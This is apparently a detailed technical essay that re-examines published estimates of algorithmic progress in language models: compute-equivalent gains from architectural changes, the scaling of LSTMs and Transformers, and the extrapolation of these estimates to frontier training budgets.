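The researchers used nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, although the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 to converge. The target was the baseline's loss at the end of its run. A variant that reached the target after 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a variant never reached the target, the researchers compared how quickly the variant and the baseline reached the variant's best loss.

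| Addition to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, without changing the mechanism. Its gain should therefore be exactly 1, so the 1.06 in the smaller model shows roughly how noisy these measurements are. It still cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 in the larger.

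Sanderson and colleagues see signs in the strong combined result that the three additions reinforce one another. But the separate gains multiply to 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger, slightly more than the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. If the components depended on one another, the product of their separate gains should have been smaller than the combined gain. The difference is only about 5 per cent and the two studies tested different sets of components, so this neither supports nor refutes the idea that the components depend on one another.

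The results also fit the two classes less well than the paper suggests. The paper classifies layer normalization, rotary positions and FlashAttention as compute-independent, yet their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a gain of 3.48 at 50 million parameters is poor evidence that a developer would get a similar gain from a much larger model.

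The evidence for compute-dependence comes from multi-query and sparse attention, whose reported gains rose towards 1 in the larger model, reaching 0.93 and 0.96. These gains conflict with the reported losses, so one or the other must be wrong. In the larger model, the baseline's lowest loss was 3.542 nats, while multi-query attention reached 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. Both variants beat the baseline within their 50,000 steps, so by the paper's own rule their gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention improved with scale by more than Sanderson and colleagues report.

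### Estimates from case studies

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from figures in earlier papers. These estimates include the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, which their own experiments did not measure:

| Advance | Estimated gain | Basis | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Training compute of translation systems | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11 | Training speed and chip-hours of published models | Dependent |
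| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | Model size and training speed | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | Training time per token | Dependent |
| Rotary positions | 1.7 | A 65-million-parameter model that matched one with 110 million | Independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | An LSTM that converged in 60 per cent of the steps | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1 | Same operations, done 2 to 4 times faster | Independent |

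The range for the Transformer comes from two comparisons that use figures from Vaswani and colleagues. The smaller of the original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while an older system took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19, while the ConvS2S ensemble took 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much.

Neither comparison involves an LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues list the 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP figure for the ConvS2S ensemble on English-to-German, but Sanderson and colleagues describe that system as the best earlier one for English-to-French. Their description conflicts with Vaswani and colleagues' statement that the larger Transformer used less than a quarter of the training compute of the previous best English-to-French model, which must then have taken more than 9.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Both ends of the range therefore come from the same design, which *Convolutional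 Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) describes as fully convolutional, meaning that it combines neighbouring tokens through layers of local filters.

An ensemble also takes more compute to train than a single network, because it combines the predictions of several networks that are each trained separately. On English-to-French, a single ConvS2S network averaged 40.51 BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. An ensemble of ten scored 41.62, about one point more for ten times the compute. Much of the 50-fold gain may therefore reflect the extra compute used for that last point, so the range can't confirm an estimate for the switch from LSTMs, although Gundlach and colleagues cite it as one.

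Sanderson and colleagues' lower estimate for sparse attention, 4.8, counts model size twice. A sparse model matched a model with twice as many parameters. Each training step took 0.55 units of time for the sparse model and 1.33 for the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues multiply the ratio of times by the ratio of sizes, but the larger model is slower partly because it is larger. The ratio of times alone is 2.4.

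Henry Josephson, one of the team, described an earlier version of the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He gives the Transformer a range of 10 to 50 and attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. That share looks too high even on the team's own figures, because the estimates in the table put it between 86 and 89 per cent when gains are measured by logarithms.

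### Benefits that a small run can't measure

Josephson cites multi-query attention as an example of a compute-dependent advance. A Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. When it generates text, it keeps a record of earlier tokens for each head. In multi-query attention, the heads share one record, which saves memory.

The saving hardly affects training. In the original tests from 2019, as Sanderson and colleagues report them, training took 13.0 microseconds per token with multi-query attention and 13.2 without it, and translation quality was almost the same. But the part of the model that generates text became 12 times faster, going from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8. Memory becomes a tighter limit as models and texts grow, which is why developers adopted the method years later. The method's practical value therefore grows with scale, but its compute-equivalent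 gain in training may not, since that measure leaves out the resources needed to run the model.

Gundlach and colleagues also did not measure gains on long texts. They trained on sequences of 128 tokens and expect the gain from rotary positions to depend on sequence length. For a text of n tokens, full attention makes a number of comparisons proportional to n², while sparse attention needs about n√n. Sparse attention saves little at 128 tokens, where comparing tokens is a small part of the total work, but at 100,000 tokens the comparisons can make up most of it.

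Very small models also divide their compute differently from large ones. Gundlach and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and at the width their 3.6-million-parameter model must have had, the table of token vectors takes up about 3.2 million parameters. None of the ablations changes this table. Their version of SwiGLU adds a matrix to each layer. This increases compute by only about 2 per cent in so small a model, but would increase it by about a third in a large model with the same proportions. Part of SwiGLU's 17 per cent gain may therefore come from extra parameters that add very little compute at this scale.

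Stability is hard to express as a saving in FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules bring small gains in efficiency but make training more reliable. A failed run of 10^15 FLOP is easy to repeat, but a failure at Chinchilla's scale wastes a lot of compute. A multiplier calculated only from successful runs leaves out the benefit of preventing these failures.

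Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, lead author of the paper that introduced compute-equivalent gains, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs take place at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Both points could be true, but neither gives much reason to extrapolate from an ablation on a model with 3.6 million parameters.

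### How tuning changes the gain from Adam

The comparison between optimizers shows how much a multiplier can depend on settings unrelated to the component. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every parameter. Adam, of which AdamW is a variant, also adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

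Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, compared Adam and SGD on a Transformer with 160 million parameters. Every run processed 1.3 billion tokens, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They varied the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes before each adjustment:

| Batch size | Loss with Adam (nats) | Loss with SGD (nats) | Approximate gain from Adam |
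|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 3.34 | 3.50 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 3.38 | 4.19 | 110 |

The losses are calculated from the perplexities that Srećković and colleagues report. The last column roughly converts them into compute gains, using the Transformer exponent of 0.093 and the irreducible loss of 1.9 nats that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to different data. Even so, the gain from one component ranges from less than twofold to about a hundredfold, depending on the batch size.

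With the number of tokens fixed, a batch of 1,024 allows only a sixteenth as many steps as a batch of 64. Srećković and colleagues explain the difference using a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, so this method gets the sign right more often, and its average progress per step grows with the square root of the batch size until the signs are almost always right. In early training, SGD's average progress per step doesn't depend on the batch size, so fewer steps mean less progress.

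SGD caught up with Adam when batches were small and training ran for enough steps. It finished ahead in a 410-million-parameter model at a batch size of 8 and in a one-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16, so Adam's compute-equivalent gain in those runs was below 1. But developers of large models need large batches to use their hardware efficiently, so Adam is worth far more to them than it was in these runs.

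Gundlach and colleagues obtained their figure of 1.67 with a batch size of 64 and the momentum that Srećković and colleagues recommend. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Their finding that Adam's advantage is scale-invariant therefore applies to small batches of fixed size. The advantage could grow if a developer enlarges the batch along with the model.

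Srećković and colleagues used more than 250 training runs to explore how step count and batch size affect the gap between two optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues retuned only the learning rate in most of their ablations, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gaps they measured. Most of their other settings came from modern practice, so the older components were probably at a disadvantage, which would make the measured gains too large.

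The same problem affects the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small LSTM with the dropout settings that a 2017 study recommended. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising its data. Turning dropout off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats, with learning rates tuned in both cases. At the LSTM's fitted exponent of 0.067, that improvement is worth about eight times the compute, as much as the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer at this scale.

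## Training LSTMs and Transformers across a range of sizes

Few researchers have trained LSTMs and Transformers side by side at many sizes. An early large study of scaling suggested that their curves would have the same slope.

### Earlier comparisons

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained language models on 0.1 to 40 per cent of the Billion Word Dataset, searching for the best model size at each step. They compared two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which update their state quite differently. For all three, the loss fell with the amount of data D as roughly D^(−0.066). The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 per cent worse than the two-layer ones, but more data helped both equally. Two speech recognition designs also had the same exponent as each other.

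Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve without making it steeper. If that were always true, researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the winner to keep its relative lead on large ones.

Their experiments don't settle the question for the Transformer, which they didn't include. They also measured slopes against data, and two designs with the same data slope can have different compute slopes, so the gain from one over the other can still change with scale. The parameter count of the best two-layer LSTM grew with dataset size D as D^0.69, and that of the best four-layer LSTM as D^0.78. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so with a fixed number of passes through the data it grows as D^1.69 for the two-layer design and D^1.78 for the four-layer design. The four-layer design therefore improves slightly less with each increase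 in compute, and the two-layer design's gain over it rises by about 12 per cent with every tenfold increase. This effect is small and may be noise.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting token embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a sequence as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. Because the comparison was by parameter count, it doesn't show how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer.

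The clearest early sign that LSTMs and Transformers scale with different slopes came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both on 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes, to predict the next moments of sound from the preceding ones. Both approached the same irreducible loss, but the reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.167) for LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for Transformers. Halving it took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but these slopes imply that the Transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows by about 40 per cent with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget, so the Transformer eventually overtakes.

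Droppo and Elibol used the same learning-rate schedule for LSTMs and Transformers. If that schedule suited the larger Transformers better than the larger LSTMs, it could explain part of the difference in slope.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models at Google, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 nats against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). A design that replaces attention with lightweight convolutions had a loss 0.03 nats higher than the standard Transformer's at the smallest size and 0.26 nats higher at the largest, where it also used more compute. The standard Transformer had the steepest slope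 of loss against compute of all the designs.

Tay and colleagues didn't include an LSTM. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so their slopes don't reflect the best use of each compute budget. But their results do undermine the advice to choose an architecture by comparing small models, because convolutions and attention performed almost the same at the smallest size.

These findings are compatible with those of Hestness and colleagues, whose language models were all recurrent, because recurrent designs may share a slope and attention may change it. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues that found little difference in data slopes between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. Before their own experiment, Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale.

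### How Gundlach and colleagues set up the experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer, the 2017-style Retro Transformer from their ablations, and a plain one-layer LSTM. They trained all three on C4, a public collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and fitted a scaling law in compute to each. The LSTM was based on a strong 2017 recipe by Melis and colleagues, but without dropout.

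The researchers varied each model's size by changing its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The Transformers had widths of up to 256 and ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs had widths of up to 384, to cover a similar range of compute, and ranged from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters. The LSTMs always had one layer, while the Transformers gained a layer for every 16 units of width, so the widest had 16 layers.

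Each design needed its own learning rates, so Gundlach and colleagues tried eight rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs of about one token per parameter. At each width they fitted a parabola to the final losses and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a power law to the best rates and used it to set the rate for every full run. The LSTM therefore got the same tuning effort as the Transformers, at least for the learning rate.

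The full runs used 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as the ablations, because stopping a run too early could distort the researchers' estimate of the best loss for each compute budget. Each run produces a curve of loss against compute. A small model's loss falls quickly at first and then levels off, while a larger model's falls more slowly but ends lower. If all the curves are plotted on one chart, the lowest loss at each level of compute forms a line called the compute-optimal envelope. A run that stops too early may never reach this line, and the envelope will then look worse than it should. Training for longer than necessary does no such harm, because the curve has already touched the line.

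Losses read in the middle of a run are slightly higher than they would be if the run had been planned to end there, because the learning rate is still more than half its peak at the halfway point. This applies to both designs, so it probably affects the gap between them less than it affects either curve.

The envelope gives total loss, but the scaling law describes only the reducible part, so the irreducible loss has to be subtracted. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 nats for all three designs. When they fitted the value instead, allowing anything from 1.3 to 2.2, it came out close to 1.9 for each design. An earlier study of Transformers on C4 had found 1.87. Even the best models were about two nats above this floor, so it can't be estimated precisely from these data, but using other reasonable values changed the exponents little.

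### The fitted curves

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the formula L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α) to each envelope. The last column shows how much of the variation each fit explains.

| Design | A | Scaling exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 |

A is the reducible loss that the formula gives for a budget of 1 FLOP, which has no practical meaning, so the LSTM's smaller A doesn't make it the better design. The modern Transformer's line starts higher but falls faster, and it crosses the LSTM's at about 10^13 FLOP, below the budget of the smallest full run.

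Switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer raised the exponent by 0.022, while all the later refinements together added 0.004. These results support treating the switch as scale-dependent and the later refinements as nearly scale-invariant.

At a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, which is the loss of 5.3 in the ablations, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9. At a reducible loss of 2.5 nats, it is 29. The formulas show how a difference of 0.026 between two exponents can have so large an effect. Solving each for compute, with R as the reducible loss, gives

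C_LSTM = (39.7/R)^(1/0.067) = (39.7/R)^14.9

C_Transformer = (86.2/R)^(1/0.093) = (86.2/R)^10.8

Reducing R from 3.4 to 2.5 divides it by 1.36. This takes 1.36^14.9, or about 98, times as much compute for the LSTM and 1.36^10.8, or about 27, times as much for the Transformer. The ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, which matches the rise from 7.9 to 29 apart from rounding.

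Dividing one formula by the other gives the gain at any LSTM budget C, approximately 0.00024·C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9:

| LSTM budget (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Transformer budget for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.92 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 3.7 |
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7.1 |
| 10^17 | 2.88 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14 |
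| 10^18 | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |

These gains are calculated from the rounded coefficients, which give 6.8 and 25 at the two losses where Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29. Changing one exponent by less than 0.0005 is enough to close the difference.

The gain of 29 is partly extrapolated. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the fitted curve gives a reducible loss of 2.9 nats at that amount of compute. An LSTM would need eight to ten times as much compute to reach 2.5 nats. Within the range where Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the gain rises from about 3 to about 15.

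That range is narrow because the experiment was small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, chips that date from 2017. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that the project was short of compute, and cautions that the way the gain grows with scale might change at larger scales. The fits don't rule this out, because a curve can look straight over two or three orders of magnitude and still bend later. Any bend would greatly affect the gains in the hundreds that come from extending these lines to much larger budgets.

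The statistical uncertainty of the fits is small by comparison. The 95 per cent interval for the LSTM's exponent is 0.067 ± 0.001, and the Transformers' intervals are narrower. But these intervals only cover scatter around the fitted line. If the large LSTMs were trained worse than the small ones, the points could still lie close to a line with the wrong slope. Gundlach and colleagues also expect tuning and the choice of data to matter more than the fitting.

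### Why the gap might widen with compute

The leading explanation is that a Transformer makes better use of distant context. An LSTM can learn short-range patterns just as well, such as how a word continues or which word completes a common phrase, because the relevant tokens have only just entered its state. But its state may no longer contain the much earlier information that other patterns depend on, such as a name or the topic of the opening sentence.

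If models learn short-range patterns first, LSTMs and Transformers should perform similarly at small compute budgets. As compute grows, more of the remaining reducible loss comes from long-range patterns. The Transformer can keep reducing that part of the loss, but the LSTM makes slower progress, so its loss curve is flatter.

Several results from Kaplan and colleagues fit this account. Their LSTMs did as well as their Transformers on early tokens but worse on later ones. Their Transformers learned short-range patterns first in training and longer-range ones afterwards. A Transformer's loss on a token also fell as a power law with the token's position in the text. The loss fell more steeply in larger models, so they benefited more from each additional stretch of context.

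Other evidence suggests that access to distant tokens is only part of the answer, and that how precisely a model retrieves information also matters. The Performer, one of the designs that Tay and colleagues tested, replaces standard attention with an approximation that takes less compute and still covers the whole text. When it grew from 224 million to 739 million parameters, its loss fell by 0.07 nats, while a standard Transformer's fell by 0.14 over nearly the same range. Recurrence itself may not hold a model back, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern recurrent design reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute.

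No token in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment had more than 127 others before it, so the account can explain their result only if it also works over short distances. Fitting a separate scaling law at each position in the sequence would be one way to test the account. If distant context is the cause, the LSTM's and the Transformer's curves should be nearly parallel for the first few tokens and spread apart for later ones. If the curves spread equally at every position, the cause must be something else, such as the Transformers' growing depth.

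### How the setup affects the result

*Gradient length.* Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM on sequences of 128 tokens but calculated its gradients over only 32 tokens at a time. This technique, called truncated backpropagation, saves memory, and the setting comes from the recipe by Melis and colleagues. The LSTM's state can still carry information from one block of 32 tokens to the next. But if storing a name at token 10 would help predict token 100, the gradient doesn't reflect this, so training never directly rewards the LSTM for storing it. The truncation makes the Transformer's gain look too large. It could also make the LSTM's slope too flat, because larger LSTMs have more capacity for long-range patterns that they aren't trained to use.

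Truncation is still a fair choice for measuring progress since the LSTMs that people actually built, but a poor one for finding out what the architecture could do. Training the LSTM with gradients over all 128 tokens would show how much of the gap truncation explains.

The short sequences, by contrast, probably make the measured gain smaller than it would be on long documents, because a Transformer has little distant context to use at 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used sequences eight times as long and saw the Transformer's advantage on the later tokens. Longer sequences would also require more compute for attention, which would offset part of the benefit, especially in small models.

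Keeping the LSTM at one layer probably did little harm within the tested range. Droppo and Elibol found that their speech LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, the widest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment should have had one or two layers. An LSTM with a width of 1,024 should have four, so a one-layer LSTM would fall further behind as it grew. Extending its curve to large budgets would exaggerate the Transformer's gain.

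To check the one-layer baseline, Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs. These did worse than the one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. If a second layer were going to help at larger sizes, the exponent should have been higher. Hestness and colleagues also found no benefit from increasing the number of layers from two to four. Both results support the one-layer baseline, though Gundlach and colleagues tested only small models, where Droppo and Elibol's rule favours one layer anyway.

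The result of this check may also reflect training problems more than the value of depth. At a width of 384, a second layer adds about 1.2 million parameters to a model of 20.5 million, or 6 per cent. With an exponent of 0.067, a 0.4 per cent cut in the reducible loss would be enough to justify the extra compute. The two-layer LSTMs did worse, so the second layer must have contributed almost nothing or made the network harder to train. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs had layer normalization and shortcut connections around their layers, which both help in training deep networks, while Gundlach and colleagues describe theirs as a vanilla LSTM.

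*The token table.* By the same arithmetic, little of the LSTM's compute went into the LSTM itself. At a width of 384, the table of vectors for the 50,257 tokens has 19.3 million parameters, 94 per cent of the total. The model uses this table to turn its state into a probability for every token, so the table also accounts for most of the compute. In the largest Transformer, the table has 12.9 million of the 29 million parameters, and more than half of the compute goes into the layers. An LSTM with a larger state and a narrower table would probably have made better use of the same compute, which would reduce the Transformer's gain.

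The table may affect the Transformer's slope too. In the smallest Transformers, nearly all the compute goes into the table, and the layers' share rises with size. Some of the improvement with scale could come from this shift, which can't continue once the layers use nearly all the compute. However, Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in a 2024 study of Transformers with the same tokenizer.

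The LSTM's exponent has no comparable outside check. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effort might improve the scaling of LSTMs. Their learning-rate trials stopped at a width of 256, so they extrapolated the rates for the four widest LSTMs, from 288 to 384, from smaller ones. The trials were also about 40 times shorter per parameter than the full runs, and Kaplan and colleagues note that short runs can tolerate higher learning rates than long ones. Gundlach and colleagues took other settings, such as the batch size and momentum, from the 2017 recipe.

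A fairly modest improvement at the top of the range would remove the difference in slope. The largest LSTM's budget is about 160 times the smallest's. Over that range, the LSTM's exponent would equal the Transformer's 0.093 if the largest LSTM's reducible loss were about 12 per cent, or 0.36 nats, lower and the smallest's were unchanged. Removing dropout had lowered the loss of one small LSTM by 0.6 nats. But the improvement would have to be concentrated in the larger models. A better setting that cut the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size would make the Transformer's gain smaller without changing how fast it grows.

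## Carrying the estimate to frontier budgets

At the budgets where Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the modern Transformer's gain never rises much above 15×. They estimate that better methods produced a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, but that figure applies to a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times that of their largest Transformer run. Most of the difference between 15× and 3,360× comes from extending two straight lines beyond the budgets they tested.

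### What makes up the 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues break the total into parts that multiply. The last column gives each part's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan-to-Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

A Kaplan-style Transformer is the 2017-style Transformer with its compute split by Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, which puts most extra compute into a larger model. Rebalancing means switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule, which grows the model and the training text at roughly the same rate. Adopting the Kaplan-style Transformer and rebalancing are both worth more at larger budgets, so Gundlach and colleagues class them as scale-dependent. Together they make up 88 per cent of the log gain.

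The researchers extended the fitted line of the 2017-style Transformer to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where it gives a gain of 1,309 over the LSTM. They calculated separately that the Kaplan rule would have wasted a factor of 3.7 in compute at that budget. Dividing 1,309 by 3.7 gives a gain of about 352 for a Kaplan-style Transformer, though they did not train one.

The rebalancing gain is therefore already included in the 1,309. If 3.7 is too high, then 352 is too low by the same factor, and the total of 3,360 does not change. The LSTM's line also assumes the best split at every budget, so 352 is the gain from a well-balanced LSTM to a badly balanced Transformer. With both designs well balanced, the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer is worth 1,309.

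The 88 per cent is the share of progress due to changes whose gain depends on scale, which is more than the share that scaling itself produced. According to the fitted lines, the 2017-style Transformer already had a gain of 5.9 over the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP. Growth in budgets beyond that level accounts for the remaining factor of about 220, or two thirds of the total log gain.

The 2.6 for "everything else" is presumably the product of two factors, since it is close to 1.33 × 2. The 1.33 is the small-scale gain of the modern Transformer over the 2017-style one, and the 2 is a literature estimate for mixture-of-experts. This calculation treats the refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant. If we instead extend the two Transformers' fitted lines, the refinements are worth 2.0 at this budget and the total rises to about 5,000. The lines' exponents differ by only 0.004, but the extrapolation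 is long enough to make that difference noticeable.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. They estimate that improved datasets contribute a factor of about 3 and tokenizers a factor of about 1.6. Including both would raise the total to about 16,000, which would leave Ho and colleagues' figure 1.4 times larger.

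I think that agreement is weak evidence. Ho and colleagues' data are compatible with totals from a few hundred to many millions, so a wide range of answers would have matched about as well. Including data and tokenizers would also lower the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88 to 74 per cent.

Comparing yearly rates makes the shortfall look bigger than it is. Gundlach and colleagues compare their own 2.1-fold a year with 2.83-fold for Ho and colleagues, but a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years is only 2.5-fold a year.

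### Whose budget is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP?

To get the gain at a given Transformer budget C, start with the reducible loss that the Transformer reaches:

R = A_T · C^(−α_T)

An LSTM needs a budget of (A_LSTM/R)^(1/α_LSTM) to reach the same R. Substituting for R and dividing by C gives the gain:

g(C) = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) · C^(α_T/α_LSTM − 1)

With the rounded coefficients for the 2017-style Transformer (74.9 and 0.089) and the LSTM (39.7 and 0.067), this becomes

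g(C) ≈ 0.000077 · C^0.328

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP the result is about 1,400, a little higher than the published 1,309. An error of less than 0.0001 in the Transformer's exponent would explain the difference.

If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the LSTM's budget, as in the paper's own CEG function f, the same coefficients give

f(C) ≈ 0.0008 · C^0.247

If the LSTM's budget is fixed, the gain is only about 230. The difference between 230 and 1,309 is too large to be due to rounding, so the headline estimate must fix the Transformer's budget. Fixing the LSTM's budget would reduce the total from 3,360 to about 600.

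Both answers come from the same two lines, but they differ because they are read at different losses and the lines are further apart at the lower one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer's line reaches a reducible loss of 0.81 nats and the LSTM's reaches 1.31. The LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 0.81, which is 1,400 times as much compute, while the Transformer would need only 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP to reach 1.31, which is 1/230 as much.

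| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the Transformer has this budget | LSTM budget needed to match it (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 29 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 13 |
| 10^20 | 280 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 70 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 230 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 3 × 10^29 | 1,400 |

Fixing the Transformer's budget is the natural choice for a history of progress, since nearly all the large language models of 2023 were Transformers and the question is how much compute would have been needed without the design. But this choice also requires the longest extrapolation of the LSTM's line, which has to extend more than eight orders of magnitude, from the roughly 10^17 FLOP used to train the study's largest LSTM to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

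The budget is lower than the phrase "compute frontier" suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues take it from a trend line through Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, as Epoch explains in its newsletter. The models vary widely in size, and the line passes through the middle of them, far below the year's largest training runs. Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 45 times as much compute as the trend value for 2023.

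GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 1,500 times the trend value. At that budget, the formula gives a gain of about 16,000 for the switch from the LSTM alone. But GPT-4's budget is eight orders of magnitude larger than that of the largest Transformer in the experiment, and an LSTM would need 3 × 10^29 FLOP to match it, more than twelve orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM tested. I don't think we can learn anything about GPT-4 from the 16,000 figure, though it does show how quickly the formula's estimates grow outside the range of the data.

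### The gain from rebalancing

The rebalancing gain needs no new training runs, because it follows from two published rules and one published formula. Gundlach and colleagues take the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Then they ask what loss a developer would get by following the Kaplan rule, which in their units is

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73

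D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, this rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens. Under the law, having too few tokens adds 0.43 nats of avoidable loss and the limited number of parameters adds another 0.09, so the model ends up 0.53 nats above the floor. The best split, about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, ends up 0.43 nats above the floor in total.

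The Kaplan-style model's reducible loss is 1.22 times as high. With a well-chosen split, Hoffmann and colleagues' reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), so a ratio of 1.22 corresponds to 1.22^(1/0.154), or about 3.7, times the compute. Carrying out the same steps for any budget gives the closed form in the paper:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

| Budget of the Kaplan-style run (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
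|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

As the budget increases, the gain first shrinks and then grows, because the Kaplan rule picks a model that is too small for small budgets and too large for large ones. The rule happens to be right somewhere below 10^19 FLOP. The paper also offers a power law, 6.13 × 10^(−12) · C^0.508, for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above. The power law is still inaccurate at 10^23 FLOP, where it gives 3.0 and the full formula gives 7.3, because it drops the parameter term, which still matters at that budget.

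In M(C), C is the budget of the Kaplan-style run, the older method, whereas the 1,309 figure is calculated at a fixed budget for the well-balanced Transformer, the newer one. A Kaplan-style run needs about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to match a balanced Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, so the rebalancing gain is 7 rather than 3.7. Using the same convention for both steps would leave a gain of about 185, not 352, for the switch from the LSTM to a Kaplan-style Transformer. The product is still 1,309, which is another reason to trust the total more than how the paper splits it between the two steps.

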